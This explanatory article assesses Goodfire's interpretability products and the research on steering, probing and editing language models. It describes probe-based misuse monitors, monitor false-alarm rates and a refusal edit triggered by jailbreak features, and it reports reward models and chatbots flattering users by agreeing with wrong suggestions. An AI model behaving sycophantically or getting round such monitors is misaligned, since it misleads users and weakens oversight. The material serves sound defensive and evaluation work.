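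The subscription buys credits, which pay for the agents' language models and time on rented graphics processors (GPUs). Customers who connect their own GPUs pay nothing extra for computing. Balsam estimates that the credits cover five to ten autonomous experiments a week, depending on the experiments' size. That is about 22 to 43 a month, or roughly $23 to $46 each if a customer uses all the credits. He says Goodfire is "not currently making significant money" at this price, but he hopes to lower it by reducing the number of tokens the agents need.

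Goodfire also still sends its own researchers to work with large customers, on projects that can cost seven figures. A year of Silico costs $12,000, but Balsam doesn't expect it to replace these projects. He thinks skilled people get more out of agents, and that Goodfire's staff are the most skilled in the world at this kind of research. If he is right, subscribers probably won't get the same results as Goodfire's staff.

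### "The precision of written software"

Goodfire says on its home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, that Silico lets customers build models "with the precision of written software" and that its methods take training "from alchemy to precision engineering". Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher, objects that such tools are "adding precision to the alchemy".

The comparison with software makes editing a model sound easier than it is. A programmer who changes a line of code can usually find out which other parts of the program use it and write tests for them. Someone who changes a feature in a large language model has no list of what depends on it, which is why off-target effects are hard to rule out. Balsam, whose view is fairly close to Bereska's, makes a more modest comparison of his own. He likens a model to an old, tangled code base, with modules that communicate when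 they shouldn't and fail to communicate when they should. He says researchers have become good at taking the code apart, but are much less good at putting it back together in a better form. He calls steering "cheating" because it shows that a mechanism matters but offers no general way to fix a model.

Goodfire offers to diagnose a model's faults, correct particular behaviours, train models better and monitor them in use. These claims need different evidence, so whether the slogan is fair also depends on which one a customer has in mind.

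Goodfire argues for diagnosis mostly with examples from scientific models. On its product page, it offers a "health check" for problems such as undertraining, and an analysis of whether predictions come from real understanding or from accidental patterns in the data. Its home page describes work with a robotics team in which Goodfire traced unstable behaviour to brittle internal features. It also describes a study of EchoJEPA, a model trained on ultrasound videos of the heart, that identified which features reflected real motion and anatomy. Goodfire's most ambitious example is a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease, which it found by interpreting a model built by the company Prima Mente. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

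A diagnosis has the advantage that people can often check it outside the model. Doctors, for example, can test a biomarker on new patients without relying on the method that suggested it. Other scientists have also examined some of this work. Goodfire's analysis of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, appeared in *Nature*. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the institute, says in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) that Goodfire's tools extracted new biological concepts from the model. But a successful diagnosis of a DNA model is weak evidence that the same company can edit a chatbot without side effects.

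There is less evidence for targeted changes, and most of it comes from single cases. Balsam says a colleague corrected a model's bad advice about drink-driving by strengthening one neuron. He says the change had no off-target effects, but how much this shows depends on how many other behaviours his colleague tested. He also describes an edit that removed a model's German but left its Dutch. A Silico user edited weights to fix a reinforcement learning run in which the model had begun to open every answer with the same token. The edit restored variety, so the user did not have to repeat the whole run.

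Goodfire has run larger experiments on improving training. It reports 58 per cent fewer hallucinations in a language model, with each intervention costing about one ninetieth as much as using another language model as judge. It also reports about 30 per cent more viable candidates from a model that proposes new materials. According to Booth, early tests in the paper on cheating suggested that the same method could also reduce flattery and discourage medical-image models from relying on misleading clues.

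Most of these results provide little evidence about Silico itself. Goodfire announced the Alzheimer's finding and an early version of the hallucination result in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, its February 2026 funding announcement, two months before it opened Silico to outside users. The company was already using a version of the platform internally, which may have helped, but the work was done by Goodfire's own researchers on problems they had chosen.

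The best evidence about the agents comes from a one-day internal hackathon. Balsam says the staff used Silico to produce classifiers that detect biological risks in protein models and an audio encoder, which turns sound into numbers for other models to use. He calls the classifiers the best of their kind and the encoder the best for its size, but adds that these were niche results and that very talented people had steered the agents. He also says Silico has helped the team several times to remove half of a robotics or biology model's parameters with no loss of performance. These are a company officer's recollections in an interview, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* discusses where research agents in general still fall short, and Balsam warns that even a brilliant one can miss a detail that invalidates its result.

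### Selling observation

Some customers only want to know what a model is doing. Rakuten needed to detect personal information, such as names and addresses, in text handled by its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that do this using SAE features from the model's activations, without changing the model.

The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every message and judge it, which takes far more computation. Suppose a layer has 8,192 activations. A simple probe multiplies each by one number, so it needs 8,192 multiplications per token, and the main model has already computed the activations. A judge model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, about a million times as many. An SAE probe needs more computation than a simple one because it first has to compute the features it uses,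 but computing a hundred features would still take fewer than a million multiplications per token. Goodfire and Rakuten report that their probes performed about as well as the judges at much lower cost. Goodfire staff told the podcast Latent Space that such probes add almost no delay.

They also found that, after training on artificial examples, SAE probes carried over to real data much better than other kinds of probes. Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team had found the reverse. Both findings may be right, since the tasks, models and changes in the data all differed. But the Rakuten result comes from the seller and its customer, and outsiders probably can't repeat a test on real messages that contain personal data. A company with a similar problem has good reason to try SAE probes alongside ordinary ones, but not yet to replace the ordinary ones.

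The general case for probes as monitors is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on Goodfire. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's researchers describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They got the best accuracy with little compute by combining probes with a language model prompted to act as a judge. Probes take so little compute that they can check every prompt, leaving only the doubtful cases for the judge, which takes more. Google has since added probes against misuse to the public versions of Gemini. Booth reports that Anthropic also uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user.

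In October 2026 Goodfire began to offer monitoring through Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Press reports give different figures for how much misbehaviour the service detects and how often it raises a false alarm. A small difference in the false-alarm rate matters to a buyer. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of them will catch 900. If it also flags 1 per cent of the harmless messages, it will raise 9,990 false alarms, and only about one alarm in twelve will be real. If it flags 0.1 per cent, it will raise 999 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms will be real. A buyer therefore needs both rates from the same test, preferably one run on the buyer's own traffic.

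### Other vendors and free tools

Goodfire has few direct competitors. Guide Labs builds interpretability into its models from the start, as in its language model Steerling-8B, so customers don't have to search a finished model for concepts. CTGT says it can change a finished model's behaviour without retraining, by finding and altering the internal features responsible.

Free tools already do much of what Ember did. Neuronpedia is a website where users can browse the SAE features of open-weight models and steer the models with them. Monitor, from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, shows which neurons are active while a small Llama model answers, and lets users strengthen or suppress them. A company that wants to try steering a small open model therefore has little reason to pay. Goodfire can still charge for its capacity to work on very large models and for its researchers' experience.

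### Who funds Goodfire

Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the first, of $7 million, which Goodfire announced in 2024. Menlo Ventures led the second, of $50 million, in April 2025, and Anthropic took part. B Capital led the third, of $150 million, in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's announcement of the third round lists investors including Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The list doesn't include Anthropic, but it ends with "and others".

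When Anthropic invested in Goodfire, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this kind of research was "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Anthropic also supplies some of the language models that Silico's agents run on, and one of its co-founders, Chris Olah, advises Goodfire. These ties don't make Amodei's opinion wrong, but it is an investor's opinion, not an independent test of the products.

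| Offering | What it reads | What it changes | Access | Price | Vendor's evidence | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember | SAE features of two Llama models | Activations at run time | Hosted; reportedly withdrawn in February 2026 | No longer on sale | Demonstrations on jailbreaks and financial texts | None known of the service; Sheshadri and colleagues used a Goodfire SAE |
| Silico | The internals and training data of the customer's model | Activations, weights, training or architecture | Subscription, on rented or own hardware | $1,000 a month | Users' projects and an internal hackathon | None known |
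| Research with Goodfire's staff | The same | The same | By agreement | Up to seven figures | Alzheimer's biomarkers, Evo 2, fewer hallucinations | Peer review of the Evo 2 work |
| Rakuten probes | SAE features of the model Rakuten uses | Nothing | Built for one customer | Not public | Joint report with Rakuten | None known |
| Monitoring on Baseten | Activations of hosted models | Nothing | Through Baseten | Not known | Detection and false-alarm rates, which press reports give differently | None known |

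## Steering a model by changing its activations

To steer a model, as Ember did, an engineer chooses a direction *v* that stands for a concept, a layer of the model and a strength α. At every token, the software replaces that layer's activations *h* with

h + αv

and the later layers compute from the result. In the earlier example, the activations were (2, 5, 1) and the direction for "cat" was (0.8, 0, 0.6). With α = 3 the new activations are (4.4, 5, 2.8), and their projection on "cat" rises from 2.2 to 5.2. A negative α pushes the other way.

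### Direction, layer and strength

The simplest way to find *v* is to average the activations on examples that contain the concept and subtract the average on examples that don't (a difference of means). The engineer can also use the direction *w* from a linear probe, or an SAE feature.

To steer a model with an SAE, engineers use the feature's decoder direction rather than the direction the encoder uses to detect it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* that a direction that detects a signal well may also include corrections for other things that vary with the signal. An engineer who added that direction to the activations would add those corrections too.

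An engineer can also fix an SAE feature at a set value, which researchers call clamping. The software computes the strength of every feature, overwrites the chosen one with α and rebuilds the activations. It then adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that the SAE's errors don't alter the model. The other features cancel out, which leaves

h + (α − z)v

where *z* is the feature's strength before the edit. Suppose the "cat" feature has a strength of 2.2 on one token and 0.4 on the next. Adding 3 gives 5.2 and 3.4, so the second token is still less about cats than the first. Clamping at 5 gives 5 on both, whatever the text is about.

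No formula gives the best layer to change, so engineers mostly try several. At an early layer the model may not have computed the concept yet, and at a late one few layers remain to act on the change. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-9B with differences of means, and the method worked about twice as well at layer 20 as at layer 31. Sometimes researchers can choose a layer because they already know what it does. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes a tool for editing pictures inside SDXL-Turbo, an image-generating model. Goodfire chose the layer at which the model determines the main elements of the foreground and background.

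Engineers also find the strength by trial. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions, had a language model grade the answers, and then tested the best strength on five other instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each feature. An Ember developer who wanted to combine several features would have needed a similar search for each one. Auto Steer chose the features and strengths for her, but Goodfire did not explain in its announcement how the function chose them, so she could judge it only by its results.

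### Golden Gate Claude and the useful range

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public try Golden Gate Claude for a day. This was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic had clamped one SAE feature far above its normal range. The feature was active on text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. With the feature clamped, the model brought the bridge into answers to unrelated questions, and when asked about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

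The demonstration was good evidence that the feature was enough to change the output. It also illustrated a problem for anyone selling steering, because mentioning a bridge in a recipe makes the recipe worse. A commercial edit has to have a noticeable effect without changing the rest of the answer. Users of Ember's demo often found only a narrow range of steering strengths between no effect and gibberish.

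This is partly because most language models rescale the activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. In the "cat" example, the activations (2, 5, 1) have a length of about 5.5, and most of it comes from the middle neuron, which has nothing to do with cats. With α = 0.1, the later layers receive almost the same numbers as before. With α = 50, the activations become (42, 5, 31), which have a length of about 52. After rescaling, the middle neuron's activation is about a tenth of what it would have been without the edit. Everything else the model had computed about the sentence shrinks in the same way, so the later layers receive little information except "cat".

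Wu and colleagues found that, with every steering method they tried, raising the strength made the models follow instructions less well. They note that this agrees with Anthropic's 2024 study of steering and social bias. At later layers, raising the strength generally made the concept more prominent in the answers. At earlier layers, raising it beyond a certain point made the concept less prominent and instruction-following worse.

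### Steering against prompting

A developer can also get a model to talk about bridges by asking it to in a prompt. Steering is worth buying only if it does something that prompting or ordinary fine-tuning can't do as well, and AxBench was the first large test of whether it does.

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they had GPT-4o mini write examples, then used 144 of them to compute directions and to fine-tune the models. They then steered the models towards the concept as they responded to everyday instructions. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

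The researchers combined the three grades with a harmonic mean, so a single bad grade lowers the score sharply. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. An answer that is fluent and mentions bridges throughout but ignores the instruction scores 0. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concept in a text. The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

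| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting won easily, and its lead was wider on the larger model. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while difference of means scored 0.24 on both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives buyers little reason to expect steering to catch up on larger models.

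Probes detected the concepts about as well as any method but were almost useless for steering, which illustrates that a direction can reveal a concept without being sufficient to change the output. SAE features behaved similarly. When the researchers chose the feature that best separated their training examples, instead of choosing one by its published label, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

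ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented for the study, also adds a single direction to the activations, but training adjusts this direction until it both detects the concept and makes the model produce the example answers. At layer 10 of the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633, close to prompting's 0.698. On the larger model, prompting was far ahead. Steering therefore works much better when someone optimises the direction for steering, though this loses part of the original appeal, which was that a developer could look up a concept in a ready-made list and strengthen it.

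AxBench may have been unfair to SAEs. A language model wrote the labels on the public list, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Steering with a mislabeled feature will fail even if the feature itself works.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by relabelling the features. They used posts that users had already tagged with topics such as "baseball", taken from eleven Stack Exchange forums on subjects from cooking to physics. For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active, then looked for the tag that best matched the posts with a high share. After discarding rare tags, and features with little influence on the model's next word, they kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the matched features.

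Features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. As a control, the researchers steered with 100 random features under their old labels and got poor scores similar to those in AxBench. The results hardly changed even when they dropped the filter for influence on the next word. Many features that simply matched a topic therefore also had a causal effect on it, which is encouraging for SAEs as a research tool.

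The result is less encouraging for a commercial product. The researchers kept only the best 50 matches, so they tested concepts that had a good feature, whereas a customer's concept may not have one. The topics were also things like baseball, which are easier to steer towards than a change of behaviour such as flattering users less. Even so, prompting worked better than steering. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this comparison puts steering at a disadvantage, because developers train their models to follow prompts. But they also describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model, and think it less useful in production for that reason.

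A single feature can also be too narrow for the concept a customer has in mind. Goodfire found no feature for a whole cat's head in its image model, only separate ones for parts such as cats' eyes and the fur around the face. A weighted blend of features produced a recognisable head. When the team used only the strongest feature in the blend, the model drew some other creature.

AxBench used ordinary requests and did not test prompts against users trying to undo them, a situation in which prompting is at a disadvantage. A jailbreak is itself a prompt, so a developer who relies on prompting to stop one needs the model to obey the developer's text over the attacker's. Goodfire's conditional edit does not depend on this, because it strengthens refusal when jailbreak features are active. Finding out whether it protects a model better than a good prompt plus a probe would require testing both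 defenses on the same attacks.

### Concepts that lie on curves

Balsam explained Ember's narrow range differently in his Cognitive Revolution interview. He argued that the tool treated each concept as a separate straight direction, while models arrange many related concepts along curves. A straight push then moves the activations to places they never reach in ordinary use, which the later layers have not learned to handle.

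His example is the days of the week, which language models represent as points around a circle. Put the seven days evenly on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 360 / 7 = 51.4 degrees apart. Monday and Friday are three steps apart if you go back through the weekend, which makes an angle of 154.3 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between two points on the circle lies at a distance from the centre equal to the cosine of half the angle between them:

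cos(154.3° / 2) = cos(77.1°) = 0.22

The midpoint is therefore less than a quarter of the way from the centre to the circle, far from every day. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 of the way out, so a short step stays close to the circle.

We can use the line from Monday to Friday as a steering vector and add it to Monday at different strengths. At strength 0.5, the activations land near the centre. At strength 1, they land on Friday. At strength 2, they are 2.9 times as far from the centre as any day. So even in this toy example, only strengths close to 1 give a sensible result.

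The vector also works from only one starting day. If you add it to Wednesday to reach Sunday, four days later, you land outside the circle, 2.2 radii from its centre. Moving four days forward from every starting day requires a rotation, which adding a fixed vector cannot produce.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), a team from Goodfire and several universities, tested the idea on real models in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They started from seven earlier studies in which ordinary steering made text less fluent or less varied, or caused unstable off-target effects. These studies include *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) and *Steering off Course* (2025). The team suspected that steering along straight lines caused these problems.

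Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with that answer. They then fitted smooth curves through these averages. The curves for days and months were closed loops, while those for letters and ages were bent, open lines.

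To steer the model from one day to another, the researchers replaced the activations at that layer with a series of 50 points, either along the curve or along the straight line between the same two ends. At each point, they recorded the probability the model gave to each day. The most probable answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, the model sometimes favoured words that were not days.

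The team also measured how unnatural the steered outputs were. Even without steering, the model assigns a little probability to neighbouring days, so its normal outputs form a curve. They calculated the distance from each steered output to the nearest point on that curve and averaged these distances over the path. A lower average means that the steered model behaved more like the unsteered one.

| Task | Steering in a straight line | Steering along the curve |
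|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The distances fell by a factor of 2.8 on average. Because the researchers had drawn the curve themselves, they also worked backwards. They chose a natural sequence of outputs and had an algorithm search for activations that would produce it. On all four tasks, the activations it found were closer to the fitted curve than to the straight line, although the match was only moderate on the task involving ages.

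Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in two dimensions. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave a language model long sequences of words, in which each word's square was next to the previous word's. The model came to represent the grid in its activations. The team could move the model's predictions up and down the grid, with little change from left to right, by steering along the fitted surface. Ember's sliders seemed to offer this kind of separate control.

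They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car climbing out of a valley. When they steered the car's position in a straight line, the car in the predicted frames blurred and then jumped to its destination. When they steered along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

These results support Balsam's claim that the shape of a concept matters, but they don't yet show that shape explains what went wrong in Ember. In the experiment, the straight line and the curve start and end at the same activations, so an engineer who only wants the model to answer "Friday" can use either at full strength. The curve helps with the stages in between. That would be valuable for a property that comes in degrees, such as formality, if someone can find its curve.

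Finding it was easy here because the order of the days of the week is well known and the model's answer names the day directly. Wurgaft and colleagues say the approach has yet to be tested on more abstract concepts such as refusal, flattery and persuasion, which affect an answer in subtler ways. They also looked only at the next token, whereas Ember's gibberish appeared in whole answers.

Balsam's own best example, adjusting the emotion in a model's answers, is closer to what a customer might want. Psychologists have long arranged emotions on a wheel by how pleasant and how intense they are, and he says nearly every language model contains a similar wheel. He says turning up a "sad" feature in Ember sometimes worked and sometimes produced gibberish, while following the wheel gives emotionally adjusted answers to basically any input, but he gave no figures. Testing the emotion wheel with AxBench's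 grading would show whether whole answers stay fluent and how the method compares with asking the model to sound sad.

### Which biases a straight edit removes

Straight-line edits do work well on some problems. The best evidence comes from reward models, the graders used in training. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for biases in five of them, including the leader of a public ranking. They then tried to remove each bias by subtracting one direction from the activations:

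h − α(v·h)v

With α = 1, this is the same edit that removed "cat" in the earlier example. The researchers computed *v* as a difference of means, for example between long and short correct answers to the same mathematics question.

The edit removed most of the bias toward long answers in the oldest of the five models. On a broad set of test answers, the correlation between length and grade fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models had the opposite bias, probably because their developers had tried to train away the first one. They graded long answers so low that a short wrong answer sometimes scored higher than a long correct one. The edit reduced that bias too.

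Reward models also became less accurate at choosing correct answers over wrong ones, by an average of 22.6 per cent, when the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answers. Removing the direction for hedging reduced this drop in all five models. A preference for answers in a certain position, such as the last option in a list, shrank in three of the five.

The three edits together did little off-target damage, lowering average accuracy on a general test of reward models from 70.1 per cent to 69.3 per cent. The length edit was also tested in a task much like real use, in which a reward model picks the best of 64 answers to a mathematics question. With the edit, the model picked a correct answer slightly more often, 62.8 per cent of the time instead of 62.1 per cent.

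To test agreement with the user, the researchers took questions that a reward model could answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then preferred the wrong answer 24 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Whenever removing the direction for agreement made the models agree less with wrong suggestions, it also made them agree less with right ones or caused other harm.

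It makes sense that a bias toward agreeing with the user is harder to remove than a bias toward length, because a user's suggestion is often correct. An engineer can remove length and keep most of correctness, but agreement and correctness overlap so much in the activations that a single direction contains some of both. Fein and colleagues also list a second bias as hard to remove, a tendency to grade answers up or down according to which language model's style they resemble.

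This result is relevant to customers who want a less flattering model, since flattery is one of the faults that vendors of editing tools most often promise to fix. It is not conclusive for chatbots, because it comes from models that grade text rather than write it, and it covers only agreement with a suggested answer, which is a small part of flattery. But it is a reason to test whether a model that has stopped agreeing with users when they are wrong still agrees when they are right.

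The study also measured the effect of edit strength. In one experiment, the researchers attached statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and checked whether each reward model preferred high confidence when it had picked the correct answer. The table shows the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness before the edit and at three edit strengths, where higher is better.

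| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

At α = 1, the edit doubled the first model's score and cut the scores of the other two by more than half. At α = 1.5, which reverses the component instead of removing it, all three scores fell to almost nothing. The range of useful strengths is therefore narrow, even for a simple edit to a model that outputs one number. It also differs between models of the same size, so a strength that worked on one model needs to be tested again on a newer one.

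### What use remains

Balsam calls steering "cheating" when it is used as a solution, but in the Cognitive Revolution interview he also called it "great" as causal proof. Steering shows what the model would have done if one of its activations had been different. It doesn't undo the training that produced the wrong activation, and Balsam would rather have a model that computes the right one to begin with.

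Steering is hard to replace as causal proof. Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant" was this kind of test, and Jørgensen and Hansen recommend feature steering to researchers for the same reason. A feature label inferred from a set of texts may reflect quirks of those texts, but if turning up a feature labeled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right.

Steering still has some practical uses. It is easy to switch on for one request and off for the next, so it suits conditional edits like Goodfire's jailbreak defence. It is also an easy way to correct a simple bias in a reward model, because a reward model writes no text that steering could garble, and its owner can check its scores against known answers.

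The case for steering is even stronger for models that can't be prompted. Prompting, the winning method on AxBench, needs a model that follows written instructions, and many scientific models don't. For example, a model trained on protein sequences can't follow a written request to add a blade to a propeller-shaped protein. Balsam says Goodfire struggled for a long time to steer such models, but can now control the number of blades by following curves. He gave no success rate, but biologists could check the claim by determining the structures of the proteins the model proposes.

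## Changing neurons and weights in a trained model

Steering ends when the engineer switches it off, so a lasting correction requires changing the weights. For a single neuron, the two methods can have the same effect. A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of outgoing weights and adds the results to the layer's output. If the activation is 3 and the outgoing weights are 0.2 and −0.1, the neuron adds 0.6 to one number in the output and subtracts 0.3 from another. An engineer can double both contributions either by doubling the activation while the model runs or by doubling the two weights and saving the model. Changing the weights requires no special software but affects every user's prompts, whereas the engineer can leave the activation change off for most requests.

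### Corrections to single neurons

Goodfire's best-documented neuron edit corrected a model's answer to a question about drink-driving. The question comes from WeirdChat, Transluce's collection of prompts that reliably draw strange answers from language models. It is whether someone who has had four drinks should drive home when everyone else has had eight, and models consistently answer yes. According to the episode notes of The Cognitive Revolution, a Goodfire researcher traced this answer to one neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough, and "steering it up" corrected the answer. Steering usually means changing activations, so the researcher probably left the weights unchanged.

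Suppose the neuron's activation is 0.5 per drink, and the model advises against driving once the activation reaches 3. After four drinks the activation is 2, so the model answers that it is fine to drive. Doubling the activation to 4 makes the model advise against it. The edit also lowers the threshold from six drinks to three, which is an improvement here. But the neuron may also be active when someone asks how much wine to buy for a party of thirty, or how much water to take on a long run. Questions like these would test Balsam's claim that the edit had no off-target effects.

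In another Goodfire example, boosting neurons for transparency reportedly flipped a model's answer to a question about disclosure "nine out of 10 times". "Boosting" could mean changing activations or weights. If the figure comes from ten trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 60 to 98 per cent, so the edit might fail two times in five. Even a higher success rate wouldn't be enough evidence, because a model that always recommends disclosure would also pass. The same boost also needs to be tested on a question where the right answer is to keep information private, such as whether a clinic should publish a patient's records.

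Goodfire's third example is the well-known error in which a model says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The neuron-level explanation comes from Transluce's 2024 work on its tool Monitor, which found that neurons associated with Bible verses and dates were active on such comparisons. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9, and 11 September comes after 9 September. Transluce corrected the answer through steering, suppressing those neurons' activations without changing the weights. Making the suppression permanent would be risky, because a model without these neurons might wrongly say that version 9.11 of a program is earlier than version 9.9.

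Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, that function can affect a model's answers to many prompts. A customer would want to know how each edited model does on a few hundred questions about alcohol, confidentiality or decimals, excluding any questions that someone looked at while choosing the neuron.

### Writing a fact into a layer

Researchers have tested weight edits far more thoroughly on facts than on other behavior, because a program can check the answers. Later work most often starts from ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. One of their edits made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

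ROME treats part of a layer as a lookup table. Within the layer, a set of neurons computes activations, and a matrix of weights *W* turns those activations into the numbers that the layer passes on. Call the list of neuron activations a key, *k*, and the output *Wk* a value. When the model reaches the end of the words "Eiffel Tower", the neurons produce the key for the tower, and the value contains information that helps later layers answer "Paris". ROME replaces *W* with a new matrix *W′* that returns a different value for that key:

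W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | The layer's weights before the edit |
| W′ | The weights after the edit |
| k* | The key for the subject, averaged over several texts that mention it |
| v* | The new value, which makes the model give the new answer |
| Wk* | The old value, which the layer returned for the subject before the edit |
| C | A matrix that records how active the neurons are, and how often together, on ordinary text |
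| C⁻¹ | The inverse of C, which gives less weight to patterns common in ordinary text |
| ᵀ | Transpose, which turns a column of numbers into a row |

The software finds *v** by starting from the old value and adjusting it in small steps until the model answers "Rome", with a penalty for other changes to the model's description of the tower. It then computes the new matrix in a single calculation. The term v* − Wk* is the desired change in the output, and the remaining factor determines how much of that change each input receives. For the key *k**, the factor is exactly 1, so the new matrix returns *v**.

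Any other key *k* receives the same change multiplied by

s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

In the simplest case, where *C* is the identity matrix, which has no effect, and all keys have length 1, *s* is the cosine of the angle between the two keys. If that cosine is 0.6 for Blackpool Tower and the Eiffel Tower, Blackpool Tower receives 60 per cent of the change that relocated the Eiffel Tower to Rome in the model. The later layers may still produce "Blackpool", but the edit makes another city more likely.

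The matrix *C* is meant to reduce this leak. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, k* is (0.6, 0.8) and the other key is (1, 0), so the keys' cosine is 0.6. Suppose also that the first neuron's average squared activation on ordinary text is 4, the second's is 1, and the two vary independently. Then C⁻¹k* is (0.15, 0.8), its product with k* is 0.73 and its product with the other key is 0.15. The leak falls from 60 per cent to 0.15 / 0.73, or 21 per cent. But a key of (0, 1), which relies on the less active neuron, now receives 0.8 / 0.73, or 110 per cent, up from 80 per cent without *C*. The correction reduces the edit's effect on common inputs but increases it on unusual ones, so a check on ordinary text could miss the inputs that the edit affects most.

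"Rank-one" means that the edit moves the output for every input along the same line, v* − Wk*, by an amount that depends on the input. Even so, editing a single fact can change every weight in the matrix. In GPT-2 XL, one of the models Meng and colleagues edited, *W* has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or 10.2 million weights.

The formula also suggests why an edited fact may not carry over to facts that follow from it. The edit acts when the neurons produce a key like the one for the Eiffel Tower. If a user asks which famous landmarks a visitor can see in Rome, the keys come from words such as "Rome" and "landmarks", so the edit may not act and the model may leave the tower out of its answer.

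Skianis and Likas found a related pattern in edits that write a whole task into a weaker model. Worked examples in a prompt shift the activations at its last token, a change researchers call a task vector. In most runs, the models doing the editing measured this shift and wrote it into the weaker model's weights. The sparsest edits wrote it into neurons that had been almost inactive. In ROME's terms, the prompt's format was the key and the task was the value, so a reworded prompt may not produce the key.

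### Whether edited facts hold

Meng and colleagues used observation to choose where to edit. In a form of activation patching, they disrupted the subject's name with random noise, then restored the activations one place at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Activations in the middle layers at the last token of the name mattered most, so they edited there.

A year later, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this step had helped. It compared where the patching method located each fact with how well edits worked at different layers. The patching results were almost no help in predicting whether an edit would succeed, and the choice of layer was a far better predictor. Edits worked even in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored. This counts against the argument that a company can edit models well because it observes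 them well. The study covers one way of locating one kind of knowledge, so a better instrument might still help. But a vendor that claims this benefit should compare its edits with edits at a layer chosen by trial.

Another 2023 study, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* by Cohen, Biran and colleagues, tested whether edited models handled related facts correctly. If an edit gives a person a new brother, the model should also update its list of that person's siblings but keep their date of birth the same. The researchers collected about 5,000 edits with questions to check for such effects. Models edited with the leading methods, including ROME, often produced the new fact but not the facts that follow from it. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of these methods, just as prompting outperformed steering in AxBench.

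High scores on the edited facts themselves also depended on lenient testing. Many studies fed the model the correct answer one token at a time and checked whether it could predict each next token. If the new answer is "Leeds City Council", this test supplies "Leeds" and checks for "City", then supplies "Leeds City" and checks for "Council", and stops there. Real users don't supply any of the answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues let edited models write their own answers to ordinary questions. Single edits succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 96.8 per cent in earlier work.

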